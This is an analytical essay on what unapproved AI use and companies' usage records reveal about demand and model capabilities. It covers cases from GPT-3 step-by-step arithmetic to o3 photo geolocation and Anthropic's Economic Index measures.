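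Lead users already have the problem, so they can describe it from experience. They would also benefit greatly from a solution, so they often try to build one themselves, and a company can then study a working solution as well as a complaint. Most customers are poor judges of anything unfamiliar. *The Sources of Innovation* (von Hippel, 1988) cites experiments in which people who had recently used an object in its ordinary way found it harder to think of a new use for it.

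Von Hippel and Urban tested the theory on software for designing printed circuit boards. They surveyed 136 users and sorted them by how early they had met new needs and how much they stood to gain. Just over a quarter qualified as lead users. Most of these had already built their own design systems, while almost none of the others had. Von Hippel and Urban then invited a handful of lead users to a workshop to specify a better product. They asked the wider group to choose between that design and alternatives that included the best system on the market. Nearly 80% of those who answered preferred the lead users' design.

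That is a strong result for a forecast of demand, but it measures preference for a described product, not purchases. The workshop also confounds the result, because a few days of concentrated design work might have produced something attractive whoever attended. *Users as innovators* (Trott, Van Der Duin and Hartmann, 2013) criticises the wider theory on conceptual, methodological and empirical grounds. It cites an earlier review which noted that findings were scarce and that users had not developed the most radical innovations of the previous 35 years.

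Franke and Lüthje (2020) argue the other side in *User Innovation*. In 21 fields, researchers asked experts for the most important innovations and then traced who had built the first working version. In the field with the highest share, users had built 87% of them. The fields include sports equipment and scientific instruments, where a user can build a prototype in a workshop, but few individuals can build a new kind of computer chip. The two positions are therefore compatible, since users often start things that suit their own work and seldom start things that need a large laboratory.

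Only a minority of people who use unapproved AI would count as lead users. In national surveys that Franke and Lüthje collected, between 1.5% and 9.6% of people had created or modified a product for their own use in the previous three years. An office worker who asks a chatbot to tidy an email isn't a lead user, but an engineer who builds a private system to search thirty years of maintenance records, because she can't find what she needs in the official database, probably is.

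Even a company that finds its lead users may not keep learning from them. Hannukainen, Mäkinen and Hyysalo (2017), in *Organisational adoption of the lead user method*, followed two companies to find out why the method fails to take hold after a successful pilot. Companies have adopted it far less widely than conventional user research, despite its documented advantages. Users also get the full benefit of a solution from the first working version and nothing for promoting it, so many good solutions never spread beyond the person who made them. Franke and Lüthje call this the diffusion shortfall.

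### The tools that left no history

These examples are all technologies that caught on. People wrote histories of VisiCalc because it changed offices, and researchers surveyed hospitals about WhatsApp because nearly everyone there was using it. Nobody wrote histories of the unapproved programs that a few office workers tried and abandoned within months. INPUT expected most of the software suppliers of 1982 to disappear long before their products were obsolete, and each presumably had some enthusiastic customers.

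Counting only the tools that later succeeded makes unapproved use look like a better forecast than it was. Suppose workers try 200 unapproved tools and ten later become standard. A historian who starts from those ten finds that unapproved use came first every time, a hit rate of 100%. A manager who had expected all 200 to become standard would have been wrong about 190. Franke and Lüthje's 87% was calculated the historian's way, because the researchers began with innovations that had already proved important.

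The research on shadow IT has a similar gap. Canale and Soulis cite a study of 27 shadow systems that organisations had discovered and then phased out, replaced or kept. The sample could not include systems that nobody discovered, or that their makers abandoned before anyone did. They also cite a review of 107 studies, which concluded that chief information officers vastly underestimate how much shadow IT their companies have.

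Repeated spending offers a partial correction. Most of INPUT's departments already planned to buy more hardware and software, out of budgets that had other claims on them, and the same kind of program appeared in department after department. A fad can spread quickly, but it is less likely to lead to a second purchase. On that evidence, unapproved use predicted broad demand fairly well when it lasted and when separate groups adopted it independently. A single enthusiast was weak evidence. Failure counts, by contrast, need correcting upward, because the only errors on record are those that somebody looked for.

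### A program whose makers knew what it could do

Any comparison between spreadsheets and AI models is limited because Bricklin and the programmer who wrote VisiCalc with him had designed its commands and knew what each one did. That programmer recalls in *Implementing VisiCalc* that they wanted the program to be unsurprising to its users. They could not know how many people would want it, or for what. Unapproved use answered those questions but revealed nothing new about what the commands could do.

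Unlike a VisiCalc user, someone using a chatbot without permission might discover an ability that its developer did not know about, because training produces abilities that nobody specified and that testers find only by trying. The older cases are good evidence that unapproved use reveals what people want, but they provide no evidence on whether it reveals what a model can do.

The difference also affects failures. Most of the mistakes auditors found were the users' own, typed into a program that then calculated correctly. These mistakes stayed in the file, so an auditor could find the same wrong formula years later. A chatbot can make mistakes itself, and may not repeat them when someone asks again. Often all that remains at work is a paragraph pasted into a report, with no sign that AI wrote it.

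## When have users found an ability before researchers measured it?

Several times, users have noticed a model's ability before any researcher measured it, with lead times from ten days to about a year and a half. In the best-documented case, players of a text adventure game discovered in July 2020 that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could do arithmetic that OpenAI had reported it getting wrong. The users who made these discoveries were hobbyists, paying customers and independent developers. None is recorded as having been an employee breaking a workplace rule.

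### Arithmetic in a fantasy game

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020. On 11 June it announced that outsiders could apply to use the model through an API, which lets other people's software send it text. AIhub collected posts by early users, one of whom explained that the service basically had one function, which was to continue text the user typed.

AI Dungeon let people use GPT-3 without going through the waiting list. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* reports that Latitude, a startup in Utah, launched the game in December 2019. A player types what a character does or says, and a language model writes what happens next. In summer 2020 OpenAI gave Latitude early access to its more powerful technology, and players who chose the game's "Dragon" setting then used a version of GPT-3.

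OpenAI's paper had reported that GPT-3 failed at most problems in some kinds of simple arithmetic, such as multiplication. According to *NN Inner Monologue* (2021), by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, players got the right answers by writing a character into the story and having her work through the problem in dialogue, one step at a time. On the anonymous message board 4chan, one player used Holo, a wise wolf from an anime series, and another used Lilly, from the video game *Katawa Shoujo*. A model of that period would probably give a wrong answer if asked for 23 × 47 outright. A character who first works out that 20 × 47 is 940 and 3 × 47 is 141 only has to add them to get 1,081.

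The steps help because errors compound. If a model gets each step right with probability *P*, and a problem has *n* steps, it gets the whole problem right with probability *P*ⁿ. Over five steps, 90% accuracy per step gives about 60% overall, while 99% gives 95%. Splitting a problem into easier steps raises *P*, which can improve the final answer more than making the model several times larger.

*NN Inner Monologue* adds a second, more speculative reason. GPT-3 had nowhere to store partial results except in the text it wrote, so a user who demanded an immediate answer got a guess. If it wrote out the steps, it could refer back to them. But people seldom show their working in the kind of text GPT-3 was trained on, so it didn't either unless something in the prompt led it to, such as a patient character explaining a sum.

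The trick also needed a large model, which helps explain when players found it. AI Dungeon had run on a smaller OpenAI model for half a year without anyone reporting the trick. Players found it within weeks of getting GPT-3.

Gwern publicised the trick early and so isn't a neutral historian, but the dates don't depend on anyone's memory. The *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, Gwern's reading list on the subject, includes screenshots of the 4chan threads and two tweets dated 17 July 2020 by a user called kleptid. However, AI Dungeon players could ask for another answer whenever they disliked the first, and nobody recorded how many answers they discarded.

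### How the finding spread, and who else had the idea

Other users adopted the method or discovered it independently within the year. One recommended having GPT-3 add an "internal monologue" in brackets. Another, Robertson, prompted it to describe how to add up a list, then ran each part in a separate session. Robertson reported almost quitting several times over the wording, and a reader who tried something similar got muddled answers.

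The first benchmark result came from Latitude, an OpenAI customer. OpenAI's paper had reported that GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "carry" in "carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water". Latitude's *How We Accidentally Gave our Bots Their Personalities* (2021) reports that one of the company's researchers looked into this in summer 2020. The researcher added a line between the question and the answer in which the model rephrased the input, and the score rose above chance. The directory lists a 2020 entry on the same test with 69% in its title, where guessing would score 50%. Latitude's explanation was that GPT-3 had the relevant knowledge but used it only after writing it down.

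Academic researchers followed in February 2021, when Reynolds and McDonell described the approach with examples. In November 2021 Nye and colleagues tested "scratchpads", space in which a model writes its intermediate results, on tasks such as long addition. Wei and colleagues at Google made the method famous with a paper published on 28 January 2022, which named it chain-of-thought prompting. They placed eight worked examples, with the reasoning written out, in front of each question. With this method, Google's PaLM model went from 18% to 57% correct on a benchmark of school maths problems.

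The tweets by kleptid came about 16 months before the scratchpad paper and 18 months before Wei and colleagues' paper. Arithmetic tests already existed, and OpenAI had run them, but nobody had published a run with a prompt that let the model show its working.

Whether the players influenced what came later is disputed. Alex Reisner (2026), a staff writer at The Atlantic, argues that AI companies are just copying a trick that gamers invented on 4chan. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a post by the AI safety company Conjecture, also credits the players. It claims that the trick took a few years to spread beyond a small circle around AI Dungeon, and that laboratories then trained it into their models and made them considerably more capable.

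Readers objected in the comments on the post. One replied that anybody who wants a model to do maths tries step-by-step working, that people inside the laboratories had discussed it many times, and that it caught on when models became good enough to benefit. Another asked why Conjecture thought the delay had "drastically" slowed progress.

The objectors have the stronger case. Eighteen months is less than "a few years", and Latitude had described the method on its public blog in the meantime. Ling and colleagues had also trained models to write out their reasoning on algebra problems by 2017. Independent rediscovery is therefore at least as likely as copying. The players' sighting was still early and accurate, but the people best placed to act on it may never have heard of it.

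Users no longer need the wolf to get a model to write out intermediate steps. By 2023, according to *NN Inner Monologue*, developers were routinely training models on text that contained worked reasoning. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) dates models trained specifically to reason to 2024, and cautions that scientists still disagree about whether "reasoning" is the right word. In this kind of training, a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check and is rewarded for correct answers. Models learn to write out intermediate steps because that earns more reward.

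### Web pages from a description

The second discovery of July 2020 spread faster. OpenAI's staff had noticed during training that GPT-3 could write Python. Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president of research, later told a conference that they learned from a user's tweet that it could also make websites in JavaScript. *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* (2023) quotes his remarks. The tweet was probably Sharif Shameem's of 13 July 2020. Shameem, a developer with early API access, had built a tool that turned descriptions, such as five buttons in random colours, into code.

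Amodei concluded that a company has to release a model to a million people before it finds out some of what the model can do, and worried that a company might unknowingly build a model that was very good at cyberattacks.

In July 2021 OpenAI published a benchmark of 164 short Python problems, which ran each piece of code to see whether it worked. GPT-3 solved none of them, while Codex, a version trained further on code, solved 29%. GPT-3's score doesn't contradict Shameem's demonstration, since laying out buttons is easier than writing a function that passes every check, and Shameem's prompts contained examples. The tweet was an excellent forecast of where models were going, but a viewer could easily have concluded from it that GPT-3 was already a competent programmer, which it wasn't.

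### Two cases from 2025

On 16 April 2025 OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model that could crop and enlarge parts of a picture while working on an answer. By the next day, subscribers were posting examples of o3 naming where photos had been taken. On 26 April the programmer Simon Willison published an account of watching it do this. On 27 April Luo, Zhang and colleagues posted *Doxing via the Lens*, a controlled test on 50 photos of people in everyday surroundings. For 60% of the photos, o3 named a location within a mile of the right one.

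A lead of ten days is short. The test needed little preparation, because anyone can collect photos whose locations they know and measure how far off each guess is. But the subscribers' posts did prompt the test by making it obvious what to measure.

The other case concerns long programming jobs. Willison had preview access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and on its release day, 24 November 2025, he reported that it had done most of the work on a large revision of one of his software projects over a weekend. Just under four weeks later, around 20 December, the testing organisation METR estimated the model's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, its longest published figure at that point. However, METR had been publishing time horizons since March, and anyone who had followed their rise would have expected a longer one from the next strong model.

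Willison's post also gives a reason for caution about such reports. Willison, an experienced programmer, had used the new model for two days when his preview access ran out with some of the work unfinished. He went back to the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and carried on at the same pace. He could not tell from the work alone how much better the new model was, and he concluded that ordinary project work was a weaker way to compare two models than he had expected.

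| Ability | First dated user report | First dated formal test | Lead time | Finder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 does arithmetic by working in steps | 17 July 2020 at the latest | 30 November 2021 (scratchpads); 28 January 2022 (chain of thought) | 16 to 18 months | Hobbyists playing AI Dungeon |
| GPT-3 writes web page code from a description | 13 July 2020 | 7 July 2021, on Python problems, where GPT-3 scored zero | 12 months | Developer with early API access |
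| o3 places everyday photos within a mile | 17 April 2025 | 27 April 2025 | 10 days | Paying subscribers |
| Claude Opus 4.5 handles long coding jobs | 24 November 2025 | About 20 December 2025 | Just under 4 weeks | Independent developer with preview access |

Users' lead over researchers was far shorter in 2025 than in 2020. Four cases can't establish a trend, especially four that became famous, but a trend is plausible because many more researchers now watch each release and have tests ready to run.

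### No rule-breakers among the finders

The cases in the table give little support to the idea that shadow AI in particular reveals new abilities. AI Dungeon players were using it for fun. Shameem and Willison worked on their own projects with access that the developers had given them, so they had no need to hide their use from an IT department. Some of the people who uploaded photos to o3 may have done so in an office that banned ChatGPT, but the record would be the same if none of them had.

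One explanation is that workers rarely discover new abilities because they ask for what they need and stop when they have it. The 4chan players wanted to see what the model could do. They gave it sums they could check immediately with a calculator, which an employee with a deadline would have little reason to do.

Another explanation is that workers find things but don't report them, as the surveys of hidden AI use suggest, whereas hobbyists gain status by posting surprising results. Both explanations would produce the same table, so these cases can't distinguish between them. The cases show that public discoveries have come from people who were free to talk, and we can't infer much from those discoveries about what workers who keep quiet have seen.

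### Abilities that laboratories found first

Developers have an advantage because they can use a model for months before any customer does. OpenAI's staff knew that GPT-3 could write Python and speak Italian before the public had used it, although Amodei described both abilities as unanticipated. Reasoning models came from deliberate training, and OpenAI announced the first of them, o1, in September 2024 with benchmark scores, so users could only discover how far the ability extended.

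In the photo case, testers had identified the general ability about 19 months before subscribers made it famous. In September 2023 OpenAI published a system card, or safety report, for GPT-4V, its first widely available model that could interpret images. The report described tests of "broad geolocation", such as naming the city in a picture. Subscribers noticed that the ability had become precise enough to be alarming, which an average score for naming cities would not have shown.

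Laboratories also tend to be first to discover a model's ability to solve hard research problems. Quanta Magazine reports that an OpenAI model solved an open problem in mathematics in May 2026. Finding such an ability takes a suitable problem, a lot of computing power and people who can check a proof, all of which companies can arrange. The user discoveries in the table needed no special equipment, and anyone could immediately recognise success.

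### Offering the model a tip

Mistaken reports are harder to find than correct ones, because most of them fade without anyone testing them. One exception is the belief that offering a model a tip improves its answers. In December 2023 a Twitter user known as thebes reported that GPT-4 wrote somewhat longer answers when the prompt promised it money. Many people took this to mean that the answers were also better, and many prompting guides repeated the advice.

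In *Prompting Science Report 3* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues tested whether offering a model a tip or threatening it improves its answers. They gave several models difficult multiple-choice questions with and without the tips and threats, and repeated each question many times. Neither generally made a significant difference to the overall score. On individual questions, a change of wording could help or hurt considerably, but there was no way to know beforehand which it would do.

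That pattern would sustain the belief. Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question correctly 60% of the time, whether or not it is offered a tip. Someone who tries one question both ways has a 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% chance of getting a right answer with the tip and a wrong one without it. Among 1,000 people who try it, about 240 would see the tip appear to work. Another 240 would see the reverse, but that result is less tempting to post.

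Users can also wrongly conclude that a model can't do something. In 2020 Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two prominent sceptics, used AI Dungeon to collect questions that GPT-3 got wrong. When Douglas Summers-Stay put those questions to GPT-3 directly, it answered half of them correctly. Latitude, the game's developer, had adapted its version of GPT-3 for adventure stories. It had also arranged for an older model, GPT-2, to write the first reply to any custom prompt, to discourage people from using the game for free access to GPT-3. Some players therefore mistook GPT-2's opening answer for GPT-3's.

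### Turning a claim into evidence

A claim from 2026 shows what checking involves. The directory lists an article by the journalist Kelsey Piper, *I Can Never Talk to an AI Anonymously Again*, with a subtitle to the effect that AI needs only 150 words to identify her. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether models can generally name the author of an unsigned passage.

The researcher should first write down the claim in a form that could be proved false. This means naming the exact model and the product it runs in, fixing the prompt, saying whether the model may search the web, and deciding what counts as a success, including whether the right name counts if it is the model's second guess. Anyone who decides this after seeing the answers will tend to judge them generously.

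The researcher next repeats the same prompt with the same passage, starting a new conversation each time, because a model's answers vary and a lucky one is more likely to reach the public. If a model succeeds on only 2% of attempts, 50 people who each try once have a 64% chance of getting at least one success. Twenty repeats would probably all fail, which would give the researcher reason to suspect that the reported success was luck.

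The test then needs writing that nobody has published, because the model may have memorised a passage that is already online or may look it up. The answer can also leak through a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, which may identify the user, or through a photo file, which may contain the coordinates of where the photo was taken. Running the test from a new account, on plain text or a screenshot of the photo, prevents most of these leaks.

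People skip the baseline more often than any other step. A model might name Piper whenever it is given a brisk essay about technology, and so be right about her and wrong about dozens of other writers. Testing it on passages by those writers would reveal this. Giving the same items to an older model would show whether the ability is new, and giving them to a well-read editor would show whether it is remarkable. In the step-by-step case, OpenAI had already published GPT-3's scores without the steps, which served as the baseline. Willison got his baseline by accident when his preview expired.

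Finally, the researcher makes a number of attempts fixed in advance, reports all of them, and counts the failures. The count gives a rate, and the number of attempts determines how precise it is. In the photo test by Luo and colleagues, there were 30 hits on 50 photos, or 60%, which is compatible with a true rate of about 46% to 72% on photos of the same kind.

A test needs more attempts to detect a smaller effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement like the one Wei and colleagues measured, from 18% to 57%, a tester needs about 20 questions for each way of prompting. Detecting an improvement from 50% to 60% takes nearly 400 for each. A few players with a calculator could therefore spot the step-by-step trick in an evening, but casual chatting was unlikely to settle whether tips work.

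## What can usage records tell us about what models can do?

The hobbyists who found new abilities in GPT-3 did not count their failed attempts. AI companies can count failures more easily because their servers store failed conversations along with the ones people posted online. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published statistics based on such records. These statistics show what people ask models to do and, less reliably, how often the models succeed. They are a poor guide to the most a model could do, because they cover only what users chose to ask.

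### From conversations to published totals

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's method, a tool of the same name that the company now calls Anthropic Insights. A Claude model reads each conversation in a random sample and answers a fixed question about it, such as what task the user wanted done. Clio converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and sorts the embeddings into groups. Claude then reads examples from each group and writes a title and a short summary. A large sample produces thousands of groups, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy, with broad headings such as writing assistance above narrow ones such as help with a dark comedy.

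Researchers see only the titles, summaries and totals. To protect users' identities, Clio has Claude leave private details out of its answer about each conversation and out of each group's summary. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or accounts. Finally, a model reads the finished summaries and deletes any group that still contains private information. In 2026, specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from data that Anthropic had prepared this way, but failed, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026).

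To test the labels, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are messier, and a topic is easier to recognise than a good result, so we can't assume Clio would be as accurate on harder questions, such as whether a model did a task well.

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports that began in 2025, uses Claude to match each conversation to an entry in O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks of each occupation. In November 2025, the most common match on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, was modifying software to correct errors, at 6% of conversations. Adding up the matches for each occupation gives its observed exposure.

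The minimum group size seriously limits the Index's use for early warning, because published totals can show that a use has become common but not that somebody has just discovered it. The Index leaves out any category with fewer than 15 conversations and 5 accounts, and any group that Clio formed by itself needs at least 500 conversations from 250 accounts. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear about ten times in a million, so the published tables would omit it even if Claude had labelled it correctly every time. They would also have omitted a few players teaching GPT-3 arithmetic through a wise wolf.

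Sorting usage by occupational task also hides new abilities, because repairing one faulty line and reorganising a whole program would both count as correcting software errors. Unless researchers measure how hard each job was, a large improvement in programming ability can leave the total unchanged.

The labels also depend on how questions are worded. Anthropic (2026), describing outside researchers' use of the system, reports that a badly phrased question can put conversations in misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. Its own staff revise their questions over several weeks. The company withheld one set of results from a team at Oxford because it strongly suspected that a misphrased question had spoiled them.

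### Five measures and a time horizon

The January edition of the Index, *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026), addressed the problem of difficulty. It used a million conversations from Claude.ai and a million records from the API, through which other companies' software uses Claude. All dated from 13 to 20 November 2025, and most involved Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Anthropic's summary.

Claude answered questions about five aspects of each conversation. For task complexity, it estimated how long a competent professional would need without AI and how long the user had taken with it, and noted whether the conversation contained several tasks. For skill, it judged whether the user could have done the task alone, and how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand the prompt and the reply. It classified the purpose as work, coursework or personal. It rated its own autonomy,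 meaning how much decision-making the user had left to it, from 1 to 5. It judged whether it had completed the task successfully.

Autonomy differs from delegation. Someone who asks for a paragraph in French delegates the whole job but leaves the model little to decide.

The measures differ between requests about software development and requests about managing everyday life. Claude estimated that the software requests would take a professional 3.3 hours on average and that 61% of them succeeded, while the everyday requests would take 1.8 hours and 78% succeeded. Claude also judged that users could have handled 96% of the everyday requests themselves, compared with 82% of the software requests.

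Success rates and estimated task times from usage records give a version of the time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Anthropic's researchers calculated the average success rate and average estimated human time for each O*NET task, then fitted a straight line to find where success crossed 50%. In the API records, success fell from around 60% for tasks under an hour to roughly 45% for tasks over five hours, and the line crossed 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, success fell so slowly that the researchers had to extend the line to about 19 hours before it reached 50%.

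| Source | Tasks | Length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| METR, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A fixed set of software tasks | 2 hours |
| METR, Claude Opus 4.5 | A fixed set of software tasks | About 5 hours |
| API records, November 2025 | Whatever customers' software sent | 3.5 hours |
| Claude.ai records, November 2025 | Whatever users asked | About 19 hours (extrapolated) |

The table uses the METR figures that Anthropic used for comparison. Sonnet 4.5 is the more relevant model because Opus 4.5 came out after the sample ended. Much the same technology therefore has a horizon of 2, 3.5 or 19 hours, depending on who measures it and where.

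Anthropic attributes the 19 hours to people in a chat breaking a long job into smaller steps and correcting the model as they go. METR's test measures how far the model gets alone. An API record contains a single request and reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer session, so it leaves no room for correction. If Anthropic is right, the three numbers measure different things, and a manager planning to give Claude a two-day job unattended should ignore the 19 hours.

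The 19-hour estimate is also sensitive to small changes in the slope. A line that starts at 67% for very short tasks and falls by 0.9 percentage points per hour reaches 50% after about 19 hours. If the true fall is 0.6 points per hour, it reaches 50% after 28 hours, and if it is 1.2 points, after 14. On a three-hour task, about the average length on Claude.ai, the predictions from those two slopes differ by less than two points, a gap that labelling errors could easily hide.

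Claude's estimates of human time are another source of error. They correlated with software developers' recorded working times. But the correlation would be just as strong if Claude doubled every estimate, and the horizon would then be twice as long as it should be.

### A model that marks its own work

Anthropic used Sonnet 4.5 to label the conversations, so the model was mostly grading its own work. The researchers compared its success ratings with a human's on a small set of transcripts that users had submitted as feedback and staff had permission to read. Asking the model a simple question about success produced ratings closer to the human's than asking an elaborate one. Anthropic describes the resulting measures as directionally accurate and warns against treating any of them as exact.

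A grader that has only the transcript can't account for what happens afterwards. If an accountant thanks Claude for a summary and finds a wrong figure in it the next morning, the record still looks like a success. How much this matters depends on how many failures the grader passes. If it passes 95% of real successes and 10% of real failures, the 67% success rate that Anthropic measured on Claude.ai implies a true rate of 67%. If it passes 30% of real failures instead, the true rate is 57%.

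The effect on the horizon could be larger. A long report is harder to check than a short one, so a grader probably misses more faults as tasks get longer. That would flatten the line and move the 50% point to longer tasks. API records may have the opposite error, because a request from the middle of a session can look unfinished even if the session ended well.

Anthropic's guidance to outside researchers warns that a Claude model required to judge every conversation will do so even when a conversation gives it no evidence. If asked about a user's attitude to running, for example, it might conclude that he dislikes running because he asked for book recommendations. Many real conversations also have no clear outcome, so a model that must label each one a success or a failure will sometimes have to guess.

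Success is easier to verify in coding, since a program either passes its checks or doesn't. In a later study of sessions in Claude Code, its programming tool, Anthropic counted a session as successful only if there was verifiable evidence, such as passing tests or work the user had saved to the project. There is no equivalent evidence for a letter to a landlord, so the most trustworthy success rates will come from the kind of work that formal tests already cover best.

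Outsiders can't regrade the conversations. Ai2, a research institute that published the logs of its own science tools, points out in *How do researchers actually use AI-powered science tools?* that AI companies' usage reports contain only aggregate results. Anthropic gave outsiders slightly more access in spring 2026, when it let METR and groups at Stanford and Oxford write their own questions and run each set on about 250,000 conversations. They still received only totals, and Claude answered their questions.

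### Tasks that people expect to work

METR gives every model the same tasks, while users bring Claude the tasks they think are worth the effort. If they avoid jobs they expect it to fail, its success rate in the usage records will be higher than it would be across all their jobs. Anthropic acknowledges this bias and adds that a better model might not improve the figures, because people would give it harder work.

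A newer model can be better at both easy and hard tasks and still have a lower success rate in usage records if users bring it more hard tasks. Suppose an older model succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and users, who know its limits, bring it four easy tasks for every hard one. Its overall success rate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76%. A newer model succeeds on 95% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones. Users notice the improvement, and soon 60% of the tasks they bring are hard. The newer model's overall success rate is then 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 50% = 68%.

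Differences in task difficulty may already affect comparisons between countries. Success rates on Claude.ai are lower in countries where people write prompts that take more education to understand. Anthropic suggests that educated populations may attempt harder tasks, which is more plausible than Claude serving educated people badly.

Usage records are also an unreliable way to compare models, because users choose different models for different tasks. Among paying Claude.ai users in February 2026, 55% of computing and mathematical conversations used Opus, Anthropic's most capable type of model at the time, compared with 45% of educational ones. If Opus had a lower success rate than a cheaper model, the reason might be that users gave it harder tasks.

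How much users leave to Claude depends on the product as well as the model. Claude Code users leave more of the decisions to Claude than chat users do, and a difference of about a quarter of a point on the five-point autonomy scale remains when both use Sonnet. The median chat that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt.

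Other changes have causes unrelated to AI. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. Questions about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. That increase would have misled an analyst who was watching tax questions for signs of a new ability.

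METR's part of the outside-researcher programme handles selection better than most. Its sample of Claude Code sessions spans the release of a new model, so the researchers could compare the periods before and after. They compared Claude's estimates of how long each task would have taken without AI with the time it actually took. Preliminary results suggest that newer models save users considerably more time. People might still have changed what they asked for within days of the release, but they had less opportunity to do so than over several months.

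### Do experienced users get more out of the same model?

If practice helps people get better results, some of an early user's failures are due to the user and not the model. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), the March 2026 edition of the Index, used data from 5 to 12 February to compare Claude.ai users who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. The longer-standing users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed.

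The two groups use Claude for different things, which could explain the gap between them. Longer-standing users were 7 points more likely to be using it for work, for instance, and newcomers asked more often about sports scores and party food. When the researchers compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, such as corporate financial analysis, the gap shrank to about 3 points. When they also controlled for the model, the purpose and the country, it was about 4 points.

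These controls don't account for people who stopped using Claude, because Anthropic can't see users who signed up a year earlier and left. If half of all new users have work that suits Claude and succeed 75% of the time, while the other half succeed 60% of the time, newcomers average 67.5%. If half of the less successful group then leaves within six months, the remaining users average 70%, which is 2.5 points higher even though nobody has learned anything. Comparing people on the same task removes some of this effect, but two people who ask for the same financial model can differ greatly in their patience and their data.

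Anthropic thinks learning by doing is the likelier explanation, but accepts that survivorship or the character of early adopters could also account for the result. Either way, the difference is modest, which suggests that people with little practice can get most of what a model can do on everyday tasks, and that elicitation is a bigger problem for unusual abilities than for ordinary ones. The effect on the time horizon is larger, because if success falls by 0.9 points per hour of task length, an extra 4 points moves the 50% mark by more than four hours.

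### From tasks to jobs

A job consists of several tasks, and the headline figures about AI and employment depend on how researchers add them up. Take a job with four tasks that occupy 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the working week. The records show people using AI for the first, with 70% success, and for the third, with 50%. AI has appeared in two tasks out of four, but those two fill 60% of the time, so coverage by time is 60%. Weighting each task by its success rate gives

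0.4 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.28 + 0.10 = 0.38

or 38%. Anthropic's name for this second figure, the share of a worker's day that Claude could perform successfully, is effective AI coverage.

The two measures can rank jobs quite differently. Claude appears in only two of a data entry worker's nine tasks, but one of them, reading and entering data from source documents, takes up most of the day, and Claude usually succeeds at it. Data entry therefore has one of the highest effective coverages. Microbiologists have a lower effective coverage than their task count implies, because Claude covers half of their tasks but not the laboratory work that takes the most time.

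Simple coverage is poor at detecting new abilities. In the November 2025 data, combined with earlier samples, 49% of occupations had seen AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks. That figure had barely changed in the February 2026 data, and nearly every task in the new sample had appeared in an earlier one. Yet Claude Opus 4.5, with a METR time horizon more than twice that of its predecessor, had come out between the two samples. Once somebody has tried AI on a task, the task counts as covered, so using a better model for it doesn't raise coverage.

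Effective coverage does rise when a model improves. If a new model raised success on the first task in the example from 70% to 90%, coverage would stay at 60% while effective coverage would rise from 38% to 46%. But effective coverage inherits both biases in the success rate, and it leaves out tasks that nobody has brought to the model. If AI could already do the second task 80% of the time, it could do 62% of the job, but effective coverage would still be 38%.

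### What users think AI could do

One way to find out about that untried work is to ask users. In April 2026 Anthropic began surveying a random sample of Claude users, and it published the first results in June. It used its privacy tools to link the answers to as many as 20 of each person's sessions from mid-May to early June, and left out anyone with fewer than five sessions. About 9,700 people remained.

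Respondents estimated the proportion of their job's tasks that AI could already complete without human help, choosing one of five bands from almost none to nearly all. For most occupations, the answers were higher than observed exposure but lower than theoretical exposure, which is researchers' estimate of the share of tasks a language model could in principle do. Broadly the same occupations ranked high and low on all three measures.

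People may say AI can do more than the usage records show because they know of abilities they haven't used, which would be direct evidence of capability overhang. Anthropic offers more ordinary explanations. Observed exposure counts every task in an occupation, while a given worker may do only some of them, and the survey reached people who use AI more than most. The question also asked what AI *could* do and covered every company's models, while the records show only what people did with Claude. The gap probably has all of these causes, and the survey doesn't separate their effects.

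The sample makes it hard to generalise. People in computing and mathematical jobs made up roughly 30% of respondents, against 4% of American workers, and only 12% of respondents were women. People with at least 15 years of experience put the share of work that AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year. Anthropic's researchers think this may be because experienced workers rely on judgement and context that AI lacks, and follow-up answers support this explanation. Early reports from a workplace will therefore differ between trainees and veterans using the same model, and trainees are less qualified to judge finished work.

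People who more often handed whole tasks to Claude also thought AI could do more of their job. They may have learned this by watching it finish tasks, or they may have delegated because they already believed it. Heavy delegators' opinions of what a new model can do would be good evidence in the first case but unreliable in the second.

Nearly six in ten respondents chose a higher band for a year from now than for today. The expected increase was about the same in every occupation, however much of the work AI was already doing. Because the forecasts didn't vary with experience of the technology, they look more like a general impression of progress than information about particular abilities.

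### Private accounts and office accounts

OpenAI's 2025 study of consumer ChatGPT use found that people used it for a wide range of personal and work activities. OpenAI's *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, August 2026) examined ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that companies buy and administer for their staff. It excluded personal accounts, the API and OpenAI's other subscription plans.

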